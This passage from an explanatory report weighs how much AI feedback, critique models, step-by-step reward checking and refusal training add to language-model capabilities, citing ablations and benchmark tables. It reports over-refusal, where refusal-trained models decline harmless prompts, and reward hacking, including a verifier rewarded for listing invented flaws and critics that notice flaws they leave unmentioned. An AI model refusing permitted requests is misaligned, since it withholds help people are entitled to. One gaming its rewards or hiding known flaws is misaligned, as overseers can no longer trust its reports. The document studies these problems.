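The Shapley value requires results for all four combinations of the two techniques, which few developers publish. DPO adds 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so its credit is the average, 2.4. Reinforcement learning adds 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it, so its credit is 1.6. The gains from the two techniques overlap very little here.

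These figures are uncertain because each comes from a single run, and about a third of DPO's advantage after reinforcement learning comes from one benchmark of science questions, GPQA. The reinforcement learning was also short. When the developers extended it to 2,300 steps for their 32-billion-parameter model, performance was still rising at the end, so reinforcement learning probably accounts for a larger share of the gains in a finished model.

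On the AIME mathematics problems, the model trained with DPO stayed ahead of the model without it even when both had 32 attempts at each problem. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The DPO model is therefore a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Whether these pairs descend from safety work

The training method, DPO, is linked to safety research through RLHF, but the data has almost no such link. No written principle guided the choice of answers, and only about 6% of the prompts came from safety data sets. Ettinger and colleagues present their approach as a way to improve capabilities, in contrast to the earlier use of preference training to align models with human values. Geng and colleagues wanted to improve models when good training data is scarce. They mention that pairs of human-level answers might one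 day train models beyond human ability, an idea from research on supervising very capable systems, but leave this for future work.

It would therefore be wrong to credit Constitutional AI with the 2.6 points, and RLHF has a claim to them only by descent.

The gains can also come with a loss of safety. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning, preference training raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6 and on AIME 2024 from 12.7 to 35.2, while the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Some of the gain in mathematics may be recovered ability, because the developers built the Instruct model from a reasoning model.

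### Model judges and rubrics

The Instruct models are better examples of training on AI feedback, because some of their preference data comes from an AI judge. GPT-4.1 scored answers from a pool of models, and the developers turned the scores into preference pairs. In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter development version, the developers compared these pairs with the ones based on model size across nine benchmarks.

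| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| New pairs, with a better judge and better answers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models' answers always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Pairs based on model size only | 57.6 |
| Pairs based on size plus the best judged pairs | 60.4 |

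Using a better judge and better answers brought no improvement at first, probably because the preferred and rejected answers had become too similar. Making the rejected answers worse helped, but even then the judge did no better than a rule that always preferred the bigger model's answer.

Using both kinds of pair raised the average score by 2.8 points over size-based pairs alone, which suggests that the judge contributed something beyond model size. But about two-thirds of this gain came from BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about one point.

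A judge can also supply the reward during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B gives each answer to an open-ended chat prompt a score between 0 and 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer. When the developers trained a model only to follow precise instructions, its scores rose on IFEval, which tests that skill, but fell on AlpacaEval, which tests chat quality. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented the drop. Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge's reward, but the mixture also included mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, which could inflate the scores of a model trained on a similar judge's rewards.

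Among current methods, rubrics are the most similar to Anthropic's written principles, but a rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt must contain, while a principle applies to every prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, along with clear and engaging writing. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a judge uses it to score answers during reinforcement learning. This extends the training to tasks that no program can check, and Lambert considers it an established way to improve scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

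An improvement after training with rubrics doesn't show how much the rubrics added. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same judge, prompts and amount of training, but no rubric. Even then, some of the difference could come from distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In one method for science questions, the model that writes the rubric sees an ideal answer and turns its key facts into criteria, so the rewards pass on part of that answer to the model being trained.

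Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a newer form of self-criticism to train its Composer 2.5 model, which it built from Kimi K2.5. During training, the model reviews its own work against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint when it finds one. It then learns to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it. As in Constitutional AI, the model's own criticism improves its answers, and training makes the improvement permanent. Cursor combined this method with other rewards, such as one for correct code, so we cannot tell from the finished model's performance how much the criticism contributed.

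### Cheaper labels, a better signal or a copied teacher

AI feedback can help in three ways. AI labels cost less than human labels, so a developer can collect more of them. Comparing answers may teach a model something that imitation does not. Or the model may be acquiring the abilities of a stronger model that writes or judges the answers, in which case preference training is just one way of copying the stronger model. Comparing a model before and after AI feedback cannot distinguish these explanations, but more careful comparisons can.

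| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Human and AI labels on the same pairs | Whether AI labels are better or only cheaper |
| The same pairs in the right order and reversed | Whether the labels matter, or any such training would help |
| DPO on pairs and imitation of the preferred answers | Whether the contrast adds to imitation |
| AI feedback and imitation of the judge's own answers | Whether copying the judge would do as well |
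| Feedback with no model stronger than the student | Whether gains remain without a stronger teacher |

Human and AI labels gave equal results on summaries and helpful dialogue, so the advantage of AI feedback on these tasks was its lower price. The study didn't test how much performance could improve if the savings were spent on more labels.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the copying explanation. At the time, many open models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback stage raised win rates by more than ten percentage points for most base models. But when the researchers had models imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, with no feedback stage, the results were as good or better. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought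 no significant improvement for the model they examined most closely. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had therefore come from using GPT-4 in place of the weaker GPT-3.5.

The tests may have favoured models trained to imitate GPT-4, because GPT-4 was also the judge and language models tend to prefer their own answers. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model can need more computation to compare answers than to write one.

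In Olmo 3, by contrast, imitating the answers of the stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the student worse. This rules out the simplest form of copying but not distillation altogether, because Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the student, and DPO might pass on some of that ability where imitation could not. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the answers were worse than those the student had already learned from. Those earlier answers came from other strong models, so distillation accounts for much of Olmo 3's ability even if the preference stage added none.

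The experiments without a stronger model provide stronger evidence. In one of the Google tests, the same version of PaLM 2 was both the judge and the starting point for training. Human raters preferred the trained model's dialogue to the original's in 66% of comparisons. A model can evidently pick out better answers than it usually writes, and training on its own judgments closes some of that gap.

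Geng and colleagues found the same on benchmarks, though the effect was small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter one, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that learning from the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student even when learning from either teacher alone would make it worse.

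Geng and colleagues' larger test matters more for practice. Tülu 3's developers had built its preference data using answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a model half its size. They trained the same instruction-tuned model on these pairs, and it matched Tülu 3's average performance on 11 benchmarks. Generating the data took about 6% as much computation. The larger models and GPT-4o's judgments had therefore added little beyond what the contrast between two small models could provide. The small models were no stronger overall than the model being trained, although they may have had abilities that their developers distilled from larger models.

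The objection that AI feedback only copies a teacher is therefore right about many of the gains reported in 2023, but wrong as a general rule. For some current models, though, copying is the stated purpose. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose developers use new forms of distillation. In a common version, the student, π, writes an answer and a teacher, T, scores each word, a, with the reward log T(a) − log π(a), which is positive when the teacher gives the word a higher probability than the student does. This method is both AI feedback and distillation, so no ablation could separate the two.

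## Critique models and step-by-step checking

A critique model points out flaws that human raters might miss but leaves the judging to them, whereas AI feedback replaces their judgment with a model's. The safety motive is that RLHF only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Checking a long program or a mathematical proof takes expertise and time, and as models improve, raters will increasingly have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves. If they reward whatever looks right, training will teach the model to make convincing mistakes.

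Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one, and critique models rely on this. A programmer who missed a bug can often see that it is real once someone points to the line. People can therefore train a critic by judging its criticisms, then use it on answers they could not assess alone. Better judgments should produce a better model, but OpenAI's two main studies of critics mostly measured the judgments.

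### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested the idea on summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a short story. Labellers wrote example summaries, criticised the model's summaries, marked which of the model's criticisms were helpful and rewrote flawed summaries. The team trained a single model to imitate all of these tasks, so any information it had about a mistake when summarising should also have been available when it wrote criticisms.

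In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some also saw eight criticisms by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, people doing their best and people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in little more time. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers without help, and gave these summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

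Labellers might have believed whatever the model suggested, so the team asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the labellers' criticisms. Labellers had noticed the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but their number rose because labellers made more criticisms with help. By the writers' judgments, each summary received on average 0.96 valid and about 0.4 invalid criticisms with help, compared with 0.62 and about 0.2 without it.

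The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they did not mention, which limits how much a person can conclude when a critique reports no flaws.

In the part of the study that measured final answers, large models improved their summaries by rewriting them in response to their own criticism, while small models did not. Using criticism beat simply asking for a better version only when the model first chose the best of several criticisms. Choosing the best of eight rewrites made without criticism seemed to work at least as well. In Constitutional AI, criticising a response before rewriting it did not noticeably help large models either.

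### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems more capable than people, trained a critic for computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the model, CriticGPT, which belongs to the GPT-4 family. They trained it in a way similar to ChatGPT, with an extra step at the start:

1. A contractor inserts subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT has written, and describes each one as a code reviewer would.
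2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several model-written critiques of the code, together with the contractor's own description of the bugs.
4. The critic goes through RLHF based on these rankings.
5. When the finished critic reviews code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of r + λh. Here r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and a larger λ favours longer critiques.

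Inserting bugs gave contractors a known flaw to look for when comparing critiques, so they agreed with each other more often. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The advantage was smaller on ChatGPT's own bugs that a human rater had already caught.

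| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as a critic | 62.7% |

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

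CriticGPT raised more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT raised fewer than CriticGPT alone and more than people alone. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, so the contractor's main contribution was to delete bad comments. No search setting made CriticGPT as thorough as the teams with as few false claims.

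The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique found a serious one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers found serious problems in only 6% of answers rated flawless. Part of this difference may come from which answers the critic flagged, but that selection would also help a company clean its training data.

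Without CriticGPT's special training, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. This is in effect a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 30, though McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. The estimate also applies only to the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without its search procedure was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT, which had received more training overall.

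### From better judging to a better model

Catching more bugs does not guarantee that raters will choose the right answer. In a more direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for a critic with a single attempt, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to such problems.

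The team also did not measure whether critiques led to a better ChatGPT. That would have required training one model on judgments from contractors with a critic and another on judgments from contractors without one, then comparing the code the two models wrote. The team considered this too expensive and assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training, although they acknowledged that a critic may have consistent biases, which RLHF could pass on to the model. The factor of 30 measures an improvement in evaluation, so it would be wrong to count it as a gain in ChatGPT's own abilities.

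### Checking each step

A reward model can also make evaluation more precise by judging each step of an answer separately. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. In outcome supervision, the model learns whether a solution's final answer is right, which a program can check. In process supervision, it learns whether each step is right, which OpenAI needed people to judge. They labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, mostly stopping at the first mistake.

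The process-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps scored at 0.99 each gets an overall score of about 0.90. If one step's score falls to 0.2, the overall score drops to about 0.18. A model trained on outcomes has to infer where a wrong solution failed, while step labels mark the error directly. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of the advantage of step labels.

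For the test, a model built from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with about 72% for outcome supervision. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the pretraining data, with 100 solutions to choose from, process supervision scored 72.9% and outcome supervision 63.8%, a difference of about 21 questions.

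The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical ones. The large process-trained reward model labelled the solutions in place of humans. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of data. Some of its advantage arose because a check of the final answer marks a solution as correct even if its reasoning is faulty. When the large reward model supplied the outcome labels and marked such solutions wrong, outcome supervision did noticeably better.

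*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had found no such advantage on easier problems. In that study, outcome feedback was enough when only the final answer mattered, and process feedback helped when the reasoning also had to be sound. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different result to the earlier study having less step-level data.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes its result as a negative alignment tax, on the grounds that process supervision is safer. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision rewards anything that reaches the right answer. The paper compared its process-trained reward model with an outcome-trained one. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, and the reward models only chose among its finished work. The study therefore measured how well the reward models evaluated solutions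 and how much this improved the choice of answers. It did not test whether training a model on step-by-step rewards would make it more capable or safer.

### What the step labels were worth

Davidson and colleagues converted the gain into compute with their straight-line shortcut. In the small models, process supervision added about 8 points to an outcome-supervised score of 52%. The large models had used roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute and scored 72% with outcome supervision, which is 20 points more. This gives:

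CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The estimate again depends on only two data points. With the large models' gain of 6 points instead of the small models' 8, the formula gives about 5. A reward model with 200 times the small models' pretraining compute produced their step labels, so some of the 8-point gain may come from knowledge transferred from that larger model.

This gain comes on top of an outcome-trained verifier, which was already a large improvement and did not begin as safety work. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed verifiers "to increase performance" on GSM8K word problems. Davidson and colleagues put the CEG of that method at more than 26, because a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier choosing the best of its 100 solutions beat a 175-billion-parameter model. Only the later change from outcome labels to step labels can be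 credited to safety research, and even that credit is mixed, since Cobbe and Kosaraju worked on both projects. The two CEGs come from different models and tests, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful total.

As with RLHF, the CEG leaves out the labellers' work. The fine-tuning took perhaps 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, but 800,000 labels would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each, and checking a line of algebra often takes longer than five seconds.

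### Critics that help a model revise

Later researchers tested more directly whether trained critics improve final answers. In the simplest method, a critic comments on a draft and the model revises it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model solved 7.88% of contest programming problems on its first attempt, 11.76% after one round of critique and revision, and 15.15% after three rounds. Revision rarely broke a working program. Other sources of feedback did worse because their errors accumulated over several rounds. The model that wrote the programs did not change, so the gain is for a system that includes a critic and uses more compute per problem.

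A model can also act as its own critic, but it seems to need training to do so. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the following results for scientific reasoning, where a model answers before and after a round of criticism. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| | First answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3 | +2.8 | −2.7 | 45.4 |
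| After training | 46.6 | +8.1 | −1.7 | 53.0 |

Before training, the model corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. Training rewarded it according to how its answer changed, for example from wrong to right. Rewarding only the final answer had taught it little about using criticism. The penalty for staying wrong needed careful adjustment, because a strong penalty made the model give up answers even when the criticism was weak. The first answer improved by only 1.3 points, so a user who never asks the model to reconsider would get little of the benefit.

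*Critique-Coder* (2025) comes closest to measuring what critique adds to a finished model. It mixed ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems with exercises in which the model critiqued solutions and earned a reward for a correct verdict. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0, compared with 56.6 for reinforcement learning alone and 54.2 for the baseline. The 2.4-point gain over reinforcement learning alone is modest, but it is an improvement in the model itself, measured against a proper control. The mixture also beat reinforcement learning alone by an average of 4.0 points on four logic tasks. Training only on critique did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning because it gave the model no practice in writing programs.

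### Critics as the source of reward

Lightman and colleagues left open whether step-by-step rewards would also work in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried them early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether that step is correct. A reward model that judges steps is also prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. The risk is smaller when a reward model only picks among finished solutions, because no model is then being trained on its scores.

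For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek relied on verifiable rewards instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the first version, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest without a learned reward model. DeepSeek kept reward models for helpfulness and safety in R1, but used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Evidently, a developer could make very large gains in mathematics without process supervision.

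*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-level reward models also typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better.

Verifiable rewards have a limit too, because many proofs have no final answer to compare. For this reason, DeepSeek returned to a learned judge ten months after R1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward for the right score even if it had invented the problems it listed. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether those problems were real. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier both supplied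 the training signal and assigned these quality scores.

The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. If its answer has the right format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-criticism. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model grades it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model gives it a 0 and explains the flaws well. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

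DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues report no model trained without the verifier, so the results don't show how much the verifier contributed. It may have contributed a great deal, since rewarding a proof in ordinary language requires a judge that can read it. The method closely resembles safety research, but there is little sign that it came from that research. Shao and colleagues aimed to improve mathematics, and they cite neither OpenAI's studies of critics nor the work of Lightman and colleagues.

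Researchers have since used written critics in other parts of reinforcement learning. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a critic predicts how well the model being trained is likely to do, an estimate that some training algorithms need. Even a strong general-purpose model made poor predictions until it was trained specifically for the task.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) applies critics to machine-learning research, where checking an idea normally means running an experiment. In one test, a trained critic supplied all of the reward, and the model being trained received no experimental results. The model's performance on both tasks still generally improved with more training, most clearly in generating graphs. But the critic's own training used experimental results, so the method reduces the need for experiments but doesn't eliminate it.

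## Red-teaming and refusal data

Red teamers look for prompts that bring out a model's worst behaviour, and developers then train the model on them. Among the techniques that began as safety work, this training seems the least likely to make a model more capable, since much of it teaches the model when not to answer. Its measured effect on general ability ranges from a small gain to the loss of most of a model's skill in mathematics, depending largely on how developers combine the safety data with the rest of the training.

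### From a failed test to a training example

A prompt that provokes a harmful answer shows only what a model should not do, so the developer still has to supply the response it wants. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how the Allen Institute for AI prepared its data:

1. The team gathered harmful prompts from real conversations with chatbots, human writers and language models.
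2. It added requests that a model should not simply carry out for reasons other than danger, such as incomplete or unanswerable questions and questions that treat the model as a person.
3. It included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that the model would learn to tell them apart.
4. It kept existing responses by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o replace those by weaker models.
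5. It removed material that overlapped with its tests.
6. It mixed the result with examples of chat, mathematics, code and other skills for instruction tuning.

Developers can also use such prompts later, in preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Safety examples are usually a small part of the data. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used Olmo 3's instruction data, in which about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations concern safety.

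This data could improve general ability. Convoluted requests give a model practice in working out what the user wants, and training on the harmless prompts is ordinary instruction tuning, often with answers from a stronger model. But a model may also learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous (over-refusal), such as a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. Training on a narrow set of short answers can also make a model lose skills that those answers don't use, much as RLHF on customers' prompts weakened InstructGPT's translation.

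### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their full data, then repeated the training with one type of data left out each time. They scored every model on 12 tests, counting the average of six safety tests as one. The table also gives the average of the other 11 scores.

| Data removed | All 12 tests | Safety | Other 11 tests | Largest loss outside safety |
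|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 93.1 | 57.1 | – |
| Safety | 58.0 | 74.7 | 56.5 | Reading with arithmetic (DROP), −1.9 |
| Chat | 58.9 | 95.2 | 55.6 | Chat quality (AlpacaEval), −4.9 |
| Persona | 58.6 | 93.9 | 55.3 | Precise instructions (IFEval), −19.2 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | 93.5 | 55.0 | Word problems (GSM8K), −12.1 |

Removing the safety data lowered the average score across the 12 tests by 2.1 points, about as much as removing the mathematics data. Most of that drop came from the safety test, which fell by 18.4 points and so lowered the average by 1.5. The other 11 tests fell by only 0.6 points on average.

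Even 0.6 points may be too high an estimate. The team trained the full recipe five times with different random seeds and got overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1. It then kept the best run, so the model in the first row scores about 0.2 points higher than a typical run. Removing the safety data also left fewer training examples, and the team found that scores generally rose with the amount of data. Replacing the safety examples with the same number of ordinary ones would have been a better control.

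The individual scores show no clear pattern. Without the safety data, the model lost between 1.3 and 1.9 points on TruthfulQA, IFEval, DROP and two closely related programming tests, but gained 1.1 on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The losses on IFEval and TruthfulQA are what one would expect if the data taught the model to read requests carefully and avoid false claims, but they are too small to establish that it did.

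Removing other datasets did lower capability scores. Without the persona data, tasks that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of many imagined people, the IFEval score fell by 19.2 points, while the mean of the other ten capability tests was unchanged. Removing the mathematics data cut the GSM8K score by 12.1 points and the MATH score by 8.0, with little effect elsewhere. Only the chat data, which came from real conversations, had a broad effect, and removing it lowered scores on ten of the 11 tests. Like the mathematics and persona data, the safety data mainly improved the skill it was meant for.

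These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning. At 70 billion parameters, averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds, so comparing one run with the safety data to one without it could not have detected an effect as small as 0.6 points.

### A larger dose, with harmless look-alikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports an experiment in which safety data made up 40% of the training examples. Its data set, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with responses. Roughly half the prompts are harmful and come with refusals, and the rest are harmless prompts that resemble them and come with helpful answers. Both halves contain direct and convoluted requests. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with refusals removed, and then trained it again with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples added.

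| Training data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate | Convoluted harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 5.84 | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| General data and older public safety data | 6.10 | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| General data and WildJailbreak's harmful prompts | 6.06 | 73.9% | 54.4% |
| General data and all parts of WildJailbreak | 6.29 | 74.6% | 1.6% |

The full mixture raised the MT-Bench score by 0.45, more than the 0.30 the team gained by moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one. But it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.3 points, while the larger model raised it by 5.9. Both tests measure chat quality, so these conflicting results are a reason not to treat the MT-Bench gain as a general improvement.

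It is also unclear whether the safety component caused the improvement. The mixture added 100,000 harmless prompts answered by GPT-3.5, which amounts to instruction tuning, and the model trained for longer. Training on the harmful prompts alone also raised the MT-Bench score by 0.22, but the test has only 80 conversations, so small differences mean little.

The composition of the data had its largest effect on over-refusal. The model that saw only harmful safety prompts refused more than half of the convoluted harmless ones, and adding the look-alikes reduced this to 1.6%. The two models' AlpacaEval scores were close, at 73.9% and 74.6%, because ordinary chat tests contain few requests that sound dangerous. A model can therefore become much less useful to a nurse or a security engineer without scoring lower on a standard benchmark.

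### The safety tax in reasoning models

Refusal training can harm the capabilities of reasoning models more than those of other models, because developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning, while a refusal is usually short. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of refusal training after reasoning training. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained it to imitate responses to 1,000 harmful questions in five passes through the set.

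They compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same short thought and a refusal. SafeChain's responses contain long reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek's R1. The last column below gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
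|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight AI chips and lowered the model's reasoning score by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data could even improve some reasoning scores, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests. The table also shows that reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

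SafeChain's effect on GPQA scores differed between two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. It lowered LIMO's score by 8.1 points but lowered the score of a model trained on R1's output by only 1.0. SafeChain's reasoning also came from an R1 model, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. SafeChain also improved safety less in the model trained on R1's output, where the rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

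The experiment is close to a worst case. The refusal training came last and contained no mathematics, code or harmless questions. Nothing in that data trains the model to keep reasoning at length, since the right response is always a short thought and a refusal. In Tülu 3, by contrast, the safety data was one of many kinds of training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure simplifies how a company trains a model, and they note that DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 aimed to improve reasoning along with helpfulness and harmlessness. Their result shows how much damage careless refusal training can do, but it is a poor estimate of how much capability a commercial model loses through safety training.

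### Safety data in the model's own words

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) noted that the known remedies, including the weight averaging that reduces RLHF's tax, still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the suspicion about unfamiliar data. In its method, DGR, the model restates the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. A filter rejects restatements that are too long or comment on the task, and restores the original text. The model then learns to imitate the resulting examples in the usual way.

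Imitation minimises the loss −log π(y|x), which suggests why this should help. A word the model already gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many unlikely words, so learning it changes the model more, including parameters the model also uses to reason.

The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and 38.3 on three safety tests before any safety training.

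| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safety, original wording | Safety, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

On MATH-500, DirectRefusal in its original wording cut accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2%, while the rewritten version cut it to 65.6%. Rewriting prevented much of the loss, but the model still lost between 9 and 16 points on average. In the 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original data and to 60.1 with the rewritten version.

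Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples while keeping the total at 600. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like those it had given before safety training. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because rewriting also replaced one fixed thought with hundreds of different ones, and the variety may have helped by itself.

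The tax disappeared in one variant, where Xie and colleagues froze the model's own parameters and trained only a small set of added ones on the rewritten data. The average reasoning score was 59.2, slightly above the original 57.8, and the safety score was 98.7. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the control run with the original wording had exactly the same scores as the untrained model on all three safety tests. Training on the original wording seems to have had almost no effect, perhaps because the learning rate was too low for such unfamiliar text.

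Models need very little data to learn to refuse. Ten examples from STAR-1 raised the average safety score from 38.3 to 98.2, about as much as the full set of 1,000 did. Ten examples from either of the other two datasets raised it to nearly 90. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which makes it another case of elicitation.

Learning when not to refuse is harder. Before training, the model answered every harmless prompt in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. After training on the full data sets, it answered about half of them with DirectRefusal or STAR-1 and 81% with R1-ACT, which includes examples of recognizing harmless requests. When trained on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of harmful requests, it answered 44%.

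### Rewards in place of imitation

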